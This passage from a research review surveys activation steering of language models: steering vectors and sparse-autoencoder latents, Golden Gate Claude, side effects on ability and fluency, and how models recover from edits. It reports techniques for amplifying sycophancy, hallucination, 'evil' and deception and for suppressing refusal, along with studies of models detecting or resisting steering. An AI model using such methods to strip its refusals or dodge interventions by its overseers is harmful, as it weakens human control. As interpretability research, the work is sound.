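Each limit covered 56 combinations of model, behavior and sign. Under the 1-point limit, 32 ended with a strength of 0. Of the other 24, 23 still changed the behavior on fresh questions, but only 9 kept the model's abilities within the limit, a survival rate of 37.5%. Of the 55 nonzero settings under the 3-point limit, 48 changed the behavior, 44 preserved abilities and 40 did both (72.7%). Under the 5-point limit, all 56 were nonzero and 43 survived (76.8%).

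The behavioral effects themselves were quite stable. Gains on the data used to choose settings had a rank correlation of 0.945 with gains on fresh data. The low survival rate under the 1-point limit may also be partly due to sampling error, as Raj acknowledges. Suppose an edit changes whether 5% of 1,500 answers are correct, half for the better and half for the worse. Its true loss is zero, but the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.05/1500), or about 1.1 points, so it would fail a 1-point limit more often than not.

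Raj also compared each of the 109 distinct nonzero settings with three types of control vector, using 20 of each. The real vector beat the 97.5th percentile of the controls in 96% of settings when the controls were random directions of the same length, in 84% when they disturbed unrelated text as much as the real vector did, and in 72.5% when they were made with shuffled labels. Twenty controls give only a rough estimate of that percentile, but a general disturbance clearly can't explain most of the gains.

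The 3-point settings lowered scores on GSM8K, which the limit did not cover, by an average of 10.24 points. They also raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 6.63%. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average prediction loss, so this corresponds to a rise in loss of about 0.06. Stronger edits raised perplexity more, with a rank correlation of 0.82.

### Gains by sign

Raj reports separate figures for raising and lowering a trait in two of the tests. The first measured sycophancy on language technology and politics, testing each vector on its own subject and on the other. The second applied the hallucination vectors to TruthfulQA. The table averages the results across models, and a positive gain means the probability moved in the intended direction.

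| Test | Average gain when lowering the trait | Average gain when raising the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, same subject | 0.073 | 0.012 |
| Sycophancy, other subject | 0.036 | 0.009 |
| Hallucination, TruthfulQA | 0.042 | 0.046 |

Lowering sycophancy worked several times better than raising it, probably because the models were already sycophantic on these questions. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used sycophancy questions from the same collection and found that Llama 3.1 8B chose the sycophantic answer 86% of the time without steering. Adding the vector at the best layer raised this only to 88%. In Raj's test on language technology, lowering sycophancy in the same model produced a gain of 0.264, while raising it produced a gain of 0.023. Hallucination showed no such gap on average, although subtracting the vector in Qwen2.5 had no clear effect.

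### From multiple choice to free text

Raj's free-form test covered sycophancy and refusal as well as hallucination. The table gives the average scores, on a scale of 0 to 4, assigned by a judge model that was not shown which edit had produced each answer.

| Behavior | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
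| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Refusal fell when Raj subtracted the vector but did not rise above its starting level when Raj added it. Hallucination rose slightly either way, even though the unsteered score had room to move far up or down. Any sizable disturbance might make a model less accurate, which could explain this rise, but Raj ran random controls only on the multiple-choice tests.

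Only Llama 3.1 gave answers that never ended. It did so on 7 of 24 prompts with refusal lowered and on 5 of 24 with hallucination raised. Raj excluded these prompts from the scores, so the table leaves out the worst failures.

The weak result is probably due in part to how Raj built the vectors. They came from activations at the answer to a multiple-choice question, which may reflect little of how a model behaves over several paragraphs. Arditi and colleagues took their refusal direction from the requests themselves, and did get models to refuse harmless requests in free text.

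Hundia and colleagues built vectors from free text for five of Raj's seven behaviors. They used one system prompt to request the behavior and another to request its opposite, then took the difference in means between each model's two sets of answers. They tested only amplification, on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B. On a scale from 0 to 1, hallucination rose from 0.15–0.28 to 0.86–1.00 at the best layer. Sycophancy rose from about 0.4 to 0.89 in all three models.

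The choice of token mattered too, as hallucination in Llama 3.1 rose only from 0.25 to 0.39 when they used just the last token of each answer. They also allowed much stronger edits than Raj did, up to ten times the vector. They required nearly all answers to be fluent but did not limit losses in knowledge or reasoning. Their results therefore show that steering can raise hallucination in free text, but not that it can do so within Raj's limits.

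Some findings do carry over between formats. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) compared several ways of building a vector and found that difference in means was usually the best in free text, as it had been in multiple choice. But in Hundia and colleagues' tests, which side of the midpoint an activation fell on was a reliable predictor only in multiple choice, where it predicted almost perfectly whether an answer showed the behavior for three of the five behaviors. Most evaluations of steering still use multiple choice, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), so their success rates may be a poor guide to how a steered model writes.

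### Which traits respond

Seven behaviors are too few to show what makes a trait steerable. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They added each trait's vector at increasing strengths and scored the trait from 0 to 100. They call a trait natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained no more than 10 points, and steerable if it started below 70 and gained at least 10. A trait is intractable if it started low and stayed there, or if the model would not produce the examples needed to build a vector.

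In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits were steerable, 24 were natural and 1 was intractable. In gpt-oss-20b, 18 were steerable, 29 were natural and 5 were intractable. The gpt-oss-20b counts exclude "evil" because the model refused to write examples of it. A vector from a fine-tuned variant of gpt-oss-20b induced that trait in the original model, so failing to extract a vector from a model doesn't prove that the model lacks the feature.

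The natural traits were mostly ones that developers train for. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness and staying focused on a goal, were natural in both models. So were empathy and trustworthiness in conversations with a hypothetical patient. The largest gains were in traits that training discourages or leaves unused. Averaged over layers, exaggeration rose by 42 points in Qwen3-8B and 45 in gpt-oss-20b. Hallucination and sycophancy were also among the most responsive traits.

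This limits what amplification can do for a well-trained model. A desirable trait that already scores 90 can gain at most 10 points, while an undesirable one that scores 5 can gain far more. Zeng and colleagues never subtracted a vector, so their results don't show that natural traits are fixed. They also had gpt-oss-20b judge its own answers, although on a third model its scores followed the same trends as another judge's.

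*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025), another version of the 50-behavior study *What Can We Actually Steer?*, compared steering Llama 3.1 8B with prompting it. Steering scored slightly higher than prompting on personality traits (90.8 against 87.9 out of 100) and on misaligned behaviors such as deception (71.3 against 69.4), but much lower on imitating public figures (51.4 against 89.1). Bas and Novak suggest that a steering vector can change a model's disposition but cannot supply the facts needed to imitate someone like Marie Curie.

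Their evidence for that division is mixed. When they separately tested different steering strengths, stock characters such as pirates reached higher peak scores than personality traits did, the reverse of the order in the comparison with prompting. As the strength increased, expression of a trait rose and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Averaged across all trials, coherence was 49 with steering and about 88 with prompting.

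Steering is similarly uneven for writing style. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, steered Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B toward 36 styles. Bullet points, step-by-step structure and a formal or informal tone were among the easiest to induce, while rhyme, screenplay format and third-person narration were among the hardest. Steering tended to work best for styles that affect a whole text and that models often use anyway. Many vectors lost much of their effect when the task changed from answering short general questions to writing emails or, especially, summarizing documents.

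Traits also interfere with each other. When Subbiah and colleagues steered toward two styles at once, average expression fell by 16 to 40 points, depending on the model and the method of combining the vectors. Zeng and colleagues tried all 171 pairs of 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B. In 40 pairs, both traits were more than 20 points weaker than when steered alone. All the traits in those pairs were steerable rather than natural.

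### Inducing and suppressing a trait with one edit

The surveys of many traits only tested amplification. Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, tested both signs on three traits. A task vector is the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original's. Adding it strengthens what the fine-tuning taught, and subtracting it weakens that. Perin and colleagues build a similar edit without fine-tuning, by turning a steering vector of length 1, s, into a change in a weight matrix:

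W' = W + a·s qᵀ

They build q from the matrix's main input directions, choosing signs so that q·x is positive for the average input x. On that input, the edited matrix therefore adds some amount of s to its output. The effect of this edit varies with the input, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector every time.

The table compares this weight edit with ordinary steering. A language model scored each trait from 0 to 100, and each cell gives the score before and after the edit.

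| Model and trait | Raised by steering | Raised by weight edit | Lowered by steering | Lowered by weight edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, evil | 0 → 14 | 0 → 63 | 95 → 59 | 95 → 0 |
| Llama 3.1, hallucination | 17 → 62 | 17 → 99 | 98 → 79 | 98 → 2 |
| Llama 3.1, sycophancy | 4 → 64 | 4 → 95 | 92 → 54 | 92 → 15 |
| Qwen2.5, evil | 0 → 9 | 0 → 62 | 70 → 13 | 70 → 0 |
| Qwen2.5, hallucination | 11 → 89 | 11 → 100 | 80 → 39 | 80 → 0 |
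| Qwen2.5, sycophancy | 4 → 90 | 4 → 90 | 65 → 11 | 65 → 3 |

Ordinary steering lowered evil more than it raised it, but raised hallucination and sycophancy more than it lowered them. The weight edit worked well in both directions, except that it raised evil only to a little over 60.

These columns don't cleanly compare raising a trait with lowering it. Perin and colleagues raised traits under ordinary prompts but lowered them under system prompts that told the model to show the trait, so the starting scores differ. An edit that counteracts such an instruction may not remove a tendency the model has on its own. They also chose each strength for how well it raised the trait, then reversed its sign, so the suppression results might improve with separate tuning.

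Some edits suppressed traits other than their target. In Llama 3.1, the weight edit against hallucination also cut the evil score from 95 to 26, while the edit against evil left the hallucination score at 94. Since a system prompt had induced both traits, the hallucination edit may have made the model less likely to follow such prompts in general.

Combining edits could also make the model less capable. Subtracting all three steering vectors at once reduced Qwen2.5's GSM8K accuracy from 79% to 6%, even though no single vector had lowered it by more than about 4 points. With the three weight edits combined, accuracy was 70%.

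### Whether one sign works better

One argument that suppression is inherently easier comes from *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), which describes attempts to replace one answer with another by weakening the features behind the first and amplifying those behind the second. Randomly chosen edits removed the original answer about as often as carefully chosen ones in most subject areas, but almost never produced the intended new one. An edit can remove an answer just by disrupting the computation behind it, but it has to target the right features to produce a particular new answer.

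That argument applies to specific answers better than to broad traits. Disrupting a model's calculation will stop it from giving the original answer, but won't necessarily make it less sycophantic. In Raj's multiple-choice tests, random vectors had almost no average effect on behavior. For traits, neither raising nor lowering consistently had the larger effect. Sycophancy was easier to lower in Raj's multiple-choice tests, where it probably started high. In Perin and colleagues' tests, ordinary steering raised sycophancy more than it lowered it, but sycophancy started at about 4 when they raised it and at 65 or 92, depending on the model, when they lowered it.

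The results also depended on the starting point when Perin and colleagues ran tests on other datasets. In Qwen2.5, raising hallucination cut accuracy on TruthfulQA from 48% to 28%, while lowering it increased accuracy only to 53%. On sycophancy questions about language technology, the unedited model already scored 93%. Raising sycophancy increased the score to 95%, and lowering it reduced the score to 88%. How far each score could move can't explain all of these differences, since accuracy on TruthfulQA could have risen well above 53%.

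There is better evidence that amplifying and subtracting traits have different side effects. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) added and subtracted vectors for six personas, including evil, humorous and passionate ones, in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Both edits eventually made the text incoherent, but amplification did so at lower strengths and more abruptly for all six personas in both models. Except for the hallucination persona, MMLU scores stayed within 0.5% of their original values even when the text was incoherent.

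Perin and colleagues' coherence scores fit this pattern. With the weight edit at equal strength, coherence was between 71 and 91 out of 100 when they raised a trait and between 84 and 98 when they lowered it. Lowering gave the higher score for every trait in both models. Part of the gap may come from the scoring. For instance, Izawa and colleagues' coherence score includes the absence of hallucinations, so amplifying hallucination lowers it almost by definition. This explanation is less likely for the humorous and passionate personas.

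Izawa and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to how far each edit takes a model from the text it normally produces. Chat models are rarely evil or helpless, so amplifying those traits leads to unfamiliar text, while suppressing them leads back toward ordinary answers. If this is right, removing a trait that a model shows by default, such as empathy, should do more damage than amplifying it. Zeng and colleagues identified many such traits but only amplified them, so we can't use their results to test this prediction.

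The location of the edit also affects how much coherence the model loses. Izawa and colleagues traced the personas largely to three attention heads (components that move information between tokens) in a single layer of each model. Steering only these heads' output still produced the personas, with much less loss of coherence than adding a vector to the whole residual stream.

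## Amplifying a single concept: Golden Gate Claude and its successors

In May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in most of its answers. Anthropic had amplified a single latent of a sparse autoencoder. Amplification is easier to test with a concept such as a bridge than with a broad trait such as sycophancy, because anyone can see whether an answer mentions a bridge.

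### The 2024 demonstration

Templeton and colleagues had found the latent in the largest of their dictionaries. Its strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge. It also fired on pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the dictionary only on text. It was the most active latent on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in every language they tried, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. Its weaker activations included other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of reading notes, warns that the label gives a false sense of security, because the text that activates the latent usually has nothing to do with the bridge. Both descriptions can be accurate if weak activations greatly outnumber strong ones.

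When Templeton and colleagues clamped the latent to ten times its highest natural value, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Nothing in the prompt had activated the latent, so the whole effect came from the edit. They also took a latent that fires on code for adding numbers, clamped it to five times its highest value, and asked for the output of a function that multiplied 1 by 2. The model answered 3 and explained that the function returned the sum. An amplified latent can therefore override what the prompt plainly states.

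Anthropic's announcement of the public version, *Golden Gate Claude*, describes how the edit changed unrelated answers. When a user asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Willison, in a piece also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, asked for names for a pet pelican, and the first suggestion was "Golden Gate". The demo stayed online for 24 hours. The announcement gives no figure for the strength of the edit.

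Anthropic's description of the edit as precise and surgical is accurate for the activations, but the edit affected the answers very broadly because the latent stayed high regardless of the topic.

Later in 2024, a team at Anthropic led by Esin Durmus tested whether steering with latents could reduce social bias. According to the summary in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026), the team found a "sweet spot" of moderate steering strengths, outside which the model's abilities declined. Steering also had off-target effects, and the effect of steering with a latent did not always match the text that activated it.

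### Why the useful range is narrow

Claude 3 Sonnet is a closed model, so outsiders could not repeat the experiment on it. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) tried it on Llama 3.1 8B, using a latent for the Eiffel Tower. The latent's highest natural value was 4.77. Adding its vector at a strength below 5 had almost no effect. Between 5 and 10, the model mentioned the tower more often, but its fluency and instruction-following fell steeply. At higher strengths, it stopped mentioning the tower and repeated fragments such as "E E E E".

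The best strength overall was 8.5, but the best strength for each prompt varied. When Louapre asked the model who it was, a strength of 8 made it claim to be a large metal structure, and a strength of 11 produced gibberish. When Louapre asked for business ideas, a strength of 8 had no obvious effect, and a strength of 11 made the model mention the Eiffel Tower.

Geometry explains part of this. At the layer Louapre edited, a typical activation has a length of about 15. Adding a vector of length 8.5 at right angles to it gives a total length of √(15² + 8.5²), or about 17.2. Llama rescales the activation to a standard length before each layer uses it, so the original content reaches the next layer at 15/17.2, or 87%, of its usual size. At a strength of 47.7, ten times the latent's natural maximum, that falls to 30%. The added vector then dominates the activation at every token and leaves the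 model little else to base its next word on, which probably explains the repetition.

Louapre found that strengths above 20 almost always produced gibberish, and could not explain how Anthropic had used five to ten times the latent's natural maximum. The multiples may not be comparable. The Eiffel Tower latent's natural maximum is about a third of the activation's length. If the bridge latent's maximum were a twentieth of the length in Sonnet, ten times that would be half the length, close to the proportion that worked best in Llama.

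Even the best setting did not work very well. On 400 ordinary instructions, a judge model gave each answer a score from 0 to 2 for mentioning the tower, for following the instruction and for fluency. The averages were 1.03, 1.35 and 0.78. Louapre combined the three scores for each answer into a harmonic mean:

overall score = 3 / (1/mention + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

This score is 0 if any of the three measures is 0, and at least 1 otherwise. The steered model averaged 0.44, so more than half of its answers must have scored 0 on at least one measure. The unedited model averaged 1.67 when a system prompt told it to mention the Eiffel Tower in every response.

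Discouraging repeated words and making the model's word choice less random improved fluency. Amplifying eight Eiffel Tower latents at once was only marginally better than amplifying one, perhaps because they duplicated one another.

Clamping the latent at 8.5 produced more mentions of the tower than adding 8.5, with no loss in fluency or instruction following. AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in January 2025, had found the opposite in Google's Gemma models. If a clamp works on the latent's own value, the two edits are identical wherever the latent is silent:

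h + (8.5 − 0)d = h + 8.5d

Addition and clamping differ only where the text has already activated the latent. If the model has just mentioned the tower, addition can raise the latent as high as 8.5 + 4.77, or about 13.3, which is well into the range that produced gibberish, while a clamp keeps it at 8.5.

However, preventing this buildup should have improved fluency, and it did not. Louapre therefore suspects that clamping counteracts other features that suppress the concept, since steered models sometimes correct themselves. The experiment tested only one concept in one model, so it can't show which operation is better in general.

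### Latents compared with prompts and simpler vectors

AxBench tested many concepts on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using the three scores that Louapre later adopted. According to Louapre, steering with latents averaged about 0.2 overall, and prompts that asked for the concept averaged about 0.9. Prompting scored roughly four times as high as steering in both studies. Simpler baselines also beat the latents in AxBench, and so did LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of additional weights.

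Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that these results understate what latents can do. AxBench had relied on existing labels for the latents and used one strength for all of them. Jørgensen and Hansen matched latents to topics using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with labels such as "baseball". For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it fired. If the share exceeded a threshold, they predicted that the post had a particular tag. A good match had both high precision (few wrong predictions) and high recall (few missed posts), and they scored this with a version of

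F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

adjusted for how common each tag was. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and kept the 50 best matches that also passed a test of causal effect.

That test is the output score from *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025). Researchers compute it by amplifying a latent once on a neutral prompt and checking how highly the model then ranks words that represent the concept. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite that paper's finding that latents that detect a concept well rarely produce it well. Jørgensen and Hansen then tried 20 strengths for each latent, choosing the best strength on some answers and scoring it on others.

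In Gemma 2 9B, the latents from several forums matched AxBench's LoRA score, but prompting still scored higher. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference. The selected latents did better than random ones when both kept their original labels, so the procedure improved the choice of latents as well as their labels.

The comparison with AxBench is not quite fair, though. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the topics for which they had found a good latent. Prompting also scored higher on these topics, so they may have been easier. Someone who wants to amplify a particular concept may find no suitable latent for it. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as controlled damage, more useful for research than in a finished product.

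Another option is to use many latents together. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, studied methods that rank latents by how differently they respond to good and bad examples, then combine the highest-ranked ones. In one test they combined the top 50 with another 50 drawn at random from ranks 50 to 150, and some of these sets worked better than the top 100.

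They attribute this to feature splitting, in which a dictionary divides one concept among several similar latents. Some of these rank low even though they steer well. Their method therefore adds the closest neighbors of the top latents, weighted by similarity. The table shows how often the models avoided toxic text when latents were ranked by differences in average activity.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 2 2B |
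|---|---|---|
| No steering | 62.8% | 62.5% |
| Difference in means | 67.9% | 70.8% |
| Top-ranked latents | 80.8% | 73.8% |
| Top-ranked latents and neighbors | 85.3% | 73.8% |

Here the latents beat the simpler vector, although the neighbors did not help in Gemma. These vectors add latents linked to good examples and subtract those linked to bad ones, so amplification alone can't explain the improvement.

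### What switching off a latent leaves alone

Clamping a latent at 0 changes an activation by −f·d, where f is the latent's current value and d is its direction, so nothing changes where the latent is inactive. The Eiffel Tower latent fires on about 7 tokens in 100,000. Clamping it at 0 would change activations only at those tokens, while adding its vector changes them at every token. Weak activations on irrelevant text also matter little, because removing them takes only a small edit.

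This protection requires the engineer to add back the part of the activation that the dictionary could not reconstruct, as Jørgensen and Hansen do. Otherwise an approximation replaces every activation, even where the latent is inactive. The protection also depends on how well the latent detects its concept. Switching off a latent that fires on legitimate text can damage answers there, and if the latent misses some uses of the concept, the edit does too. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen point out that a latent can miss uses when the dictionary splits a concept or another latent absorbs part of it. Even so, an edit that acts only when a feature is present is attractive for removing unwanted content, and researchers have tried it for unlearning hazardous knowledge.

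Subtraction lacks this protection because it changes every token. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested it with what they call a steering grid, which combines each type of edit (one latent, several latents or a random direction) with a range of strengths, from strongly negative to strongly positive.

An experiment on Qwen3-1.7B used three latents with nearly perpendicular directions, labeled as philosophy of mind, wonder at the cosmos, and the disclaimers with which a model describes itself as an AI. The model was also given three unrelated tasks, which were to write a recipe for tomato soup, explain a car engine and describe how to change a tire. Subtracting any one latent at a strength of 500 left these answers intact. Subtracting all three at that strength sometimes produced text laid out like a recipe but with meaningless codes in place of the content. The table counts answers with such codes,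 including answers to three introspective questions.

| Edit | Strength | Answers with meaningless codes |
|---|---|---|
| All three latents | −500 each | 7 of 72 |
| Philosophy latent alone | −1,000 | 1 of 90 |
| 50 random directions | −1,000 | 6 of 2,400 |
| Five other sets of three latents | −500 each | 0 of 360 |

The first three edits changed the activations' length and angle by about the same amount, so the size of the disturbance doesn't explain the difference. The other sets of three never produced the codes, but between 8% and 54% of their answers failed a standard check for loops and very short outputs, compared with 4% for the original set.

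These results are consistent with the argument about switching a latent off. The three latents were probably almost inactive during a soup recipe, so clamping them at 0 would have changed very little. Subtraction instead pushed the activations far past that point.

Moderate subtraction was less intrusive than amplification in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers tested a latent linked to AI capabilities and popular science. When they added it at a strength of 10, vocabulary from those subjects appeared in 50% to 80% of answers to the unrelated tasks, up from none. When they subtracted it at the same strength, the share of introspective answers with that vocabulary fell from 97% to 40%. None of the answers to the unrelated tasks failed the standard check, although their variety of words fell to 80% of normal. At −17.9, 12.5% of those answers failed and variety fell to 27% of normal, while random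 directions of the same size caused no failures.

Measuring variety matters because the standard check misses a lot of damage. In some of the Qwen3 tests, the check flagged no answers even though the text had only about a third of its usual variety. A range of strengths that passes this check may therefore be too wide.

The grid also shows that a latent's label is a poor guide to what amplifying it does. Without steering, Qwen3 included a disclaimer in 87.5% of answers to questions about its identity. Adding the disclaimer latent at a strength of 500 lowered this to 34.4%, and at 1,000 to zero. The model often adopted a contemplative voice instead, but at 500 only 12 of 96 answers were free of recycled phrases. Subtracting a similar latent in Gemma 2 2B changed the model's voice more cleanly. Disclaimers fell from 97% to 61% of answers, and the model used "we" for itself in every answer,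 with almost no loss of variety.

### Predicting side effects or designing them out

Testing every latent at every strength takes a lot of compute. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict which latents would steer with few side effects, using only measurements made before the edit. These included how close a latent's direction is to others, which latents fire alongside it, and how strongly its direction affects which words the model outputs.

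Steering by a small amount a along a direction d changes another feature by roughly a(g·d), where g is the direction that feature is most sensitive to. A direction that overlaps with many others should therefore disturb many features. Duan steered with 300 latents in each of four models and counted how many latents in a later layer changed noticeably. The rank correlation between predicted and measured counts was 0.56 in GPT-2 small, 0.61 in Pythia-70M, 0.38 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.63 in Llama 3.1 8B.

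Duan then used the forecasts to pick clean and messy latents from those held out of the fitting, and steered with them on new text. Consistency measures how similarly an edit shifts the model's predictions across contexts, with a maximum of 1. Spread is the number of other latents the edit disturbs, relative to the size of its intended effect.

| Model | Consistency, clean vs. messy | Spread, clean vs. messy |
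|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 vs. 0.538 | 3.49 vs. 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 vs. 0.803 | 0.68 vs. 0.71 (not significant) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 vs. 0.214 (not significant) | 0.433 vs. 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 vs. 0.212 (not significant) | 0.209 vs. 0.281 |

The forecasts helped in every model, but only GPT-2 small improved on both measures. The most informative measurement also differed between models, so each new model needs its own forecast. Duan edited only the last token, mostly at one strength. Doubling the strength in GPT-2 small weakened the advantage in spread. The approximation behind the forecasts holds only for small edits, so the forecasts may be less useful at the strengths needed to change the subject of a conversation. Duan also counted disturbed latents instead of checking whether answers got worse.

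In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) instead designed vectors to have fewer side effects. They first measured how steering with a latent changes Gemma 2 2B's output. One latent fires on the name of a month after a day, as in "1st of January". Adding its direction made the model write the digits of years, apparently because a year often comes next.

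They repeated this measurement for 50,000 steering vectors and fitted a linear formula that predicts the average change in every latent, ŷ = xM + b. Here x is the steering vector and b is the part of the change common to all vectors. To target latent j, they used

s = M_j / ‖M_j‖ − Mb / ‖Mb‖

The first term is the direction that, according to the formula, should raise latent j most efficiently. The second is the direction that would increase the changes common to all steering vectors, so subtracting it counteracts them. The method therefore amplifies a wanted feature and subtracts general side effects.

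Chalnev and colleagues asked the model to continue the words "I think" while they steered it toward nine topics. They multiplied a score for the topic by a score for coherence, each from 0 to 1, and reported the highest product across all steering strengths.

| Topic | Latent's own direction | Difference in means | Targeted vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Wedding | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
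| Praise | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Christian | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Average of all nine | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

The targeted vector was best on seven topics. The latent's own direction was the weakest on average, in line with AxBench, but it beat the difference in means on weddings and praise. The targeted vector still had an upper limit on strength. When Chalnev and colleagues turned the London vector up well past its best setting, the model wrote only about fashion shows and art exhibitions in London. In the larger Gemma 2 9B, the difference in means sometimes did better than the targeted vector. The tests covered only short continuations by base models, so it is unclear how well the method would work in a chat model.

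## How models recover from an edit

An edit changes an activation at one point in a model, and the computation that follows can counteract it. Later layers can do this while the model processes a single token, and the model can also move away from the edited behavior as it writes more of its answer. Neither kind of recovery needs further training. Training can also bring a behavior back, sometimes by rebuilding a direction that an engineer removed. Glass and colleagues found that a behavior can also return through training while the edit to the weights stays in place.

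### Restarting an answer under steering

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) amplified latents unrelated to the user's question. They asked five models 38 everyday questions, such as how to organize a closet, and added one latent's direction at every token of the answer. For each latent, they looked for the strength at which a judge model gave first attempts an average score of 30 out of 100. Much weaker edits had hardly any effect, and much stronger ones produced gibberish.

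In one trial, McKenzie and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while amplifying a latent for human body positions. The model first wrote that the method depends on the position of the body, and gave instructions to stand with feet together and count each "zap" felt. After a similar passage about sitting, it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", apologized, and gave a real explanation of probability. The judge scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75. The latent stayed amplified throughout, and the second attempt still included a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

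The table shows how often Llama-3.3-70B explicitly started over, and how often the last attempt was better than the first.

| Condition | Answers restarted | Answers restarted and improved |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | 0% |
| Steering | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Steering, with an instruction to return to the topic | 31.7% | 14.8% |
| Steering, with 26 chosen latents ablated | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Steering, with 26 random latents ablated | 7.9% | 4.2% |

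In the four smaller models, from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, fewer than 1% of steered answers recovered. Without steering, none of the models restarted in a combined 7,892 trials. Only one large model was tested, so the difference between it and the smaller models could come from its size, architecture or training. The recovery didn't depend on sparse autoencoders, since vectors made from Wikipedia articles gave a similar rate of 3.6%, though in only 278 answers.

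These figures exclude answers that gradually returned to the topic without saying so. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second judge to detect such answers, but they did not rely on its scores because they were far higher than a human rater's.

Adding an instruction to stop and get back on track if it went off topic made the model restart about four times as often, but still only about half of the restarts led to a better answer. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on invented examples of self-correction also made restarts more common without raising their success rate.

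McKenzie and colleagues found the 26 latents by comparing correct pairs of questions and answers with shuffled pairs. Ablating them cut successful recoveries by 27%, while ablating random latents with similar activity did not reduce recoveries. On 20 new questions, the recovery rate fell from 5.0% to 3.8%, but each condition had only about 240 answers, so the drop was from roughly 12 recoveries to 9. Some of the latents were more active when the text was on topic, so the set does not simply detect off-topic text. Hodgeson (2026), in an article for the company behind the research, *Endogenous Steering Resistance*, acknowledges that the other 73% of the effect remains unexplained.

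### Detecting an error and staying on topic

A model might restart because it detected the edit in its own activations, or only because its answer so far looked wrong. To separate these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues took the openings of steered, off-topic answers and had the model continue them without steering. It restarted 7.0% to 13.5% of the time, depending on the length of the opening, and about 95% of these restarts improved the answer. With steering left on, the model restarted only 2% to 3% of its answers to the same questions, and about half of those restarts improved the answer. Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and steering makes the correction less likely to work.

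Staying on topic after a restart is harder to explain. On-topic text makes more on-topic text likely, so the model might simply have been continuing from the on-topic text before it. McKenzie and colleagues tested this with 447 recovered answers. Steered continuations had an average relevance score of 8.7 with no on-topic text before them, and 30.4 when they followed an on-topic passage written without steering. The model's own text after a restart scored 54.5, although steering was still on.

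The on-topic passage thus accounts for 21.8 points of the 45.8-point gain. The rest could come from the wording of the correction or from a mechanism inside the model that counteracts the steering. Selection could also explain part of it, since the 447 answers were chosen because they had recovered, while the comparison texts were not.

A model that can detect steering may not resist it. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report whether a steering vector had been added and which concept it represented. The best model detected 95.5% of added vectors, with no false alarms on unedited inputs. But when the researchers steered five of the models toward wrong answers to factual questions, all five gave the wrong answer more often than before the fine-tuning. In Gemma 2 9B, the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. This was partly because strong steering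 often made the original models incoherent, while the fine-tuned ones gave the wrong answer fluently.

### Self-repair after an ablation

When researchers ablate one component of a model, later components often change their output and restore part of what was lost. This is called self-repair, and it can happen within the computation of a single token. Researchers usually measure it in logits, the scores that a model converts into next-token probabilities. A component's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to a token's logit. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define

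self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If an attention head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues measured this recovery in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. On 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played, they ablated each layer's attention and MLP outputs one at a time, replacing them with outputs from other prompts. When they ablated attention in the middle layers, later components restored about 70% of the lost logit. In some cases, a later attention layer contributed more than before, which the paper calls the Hydra effect. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the leading token, also lowered it less.

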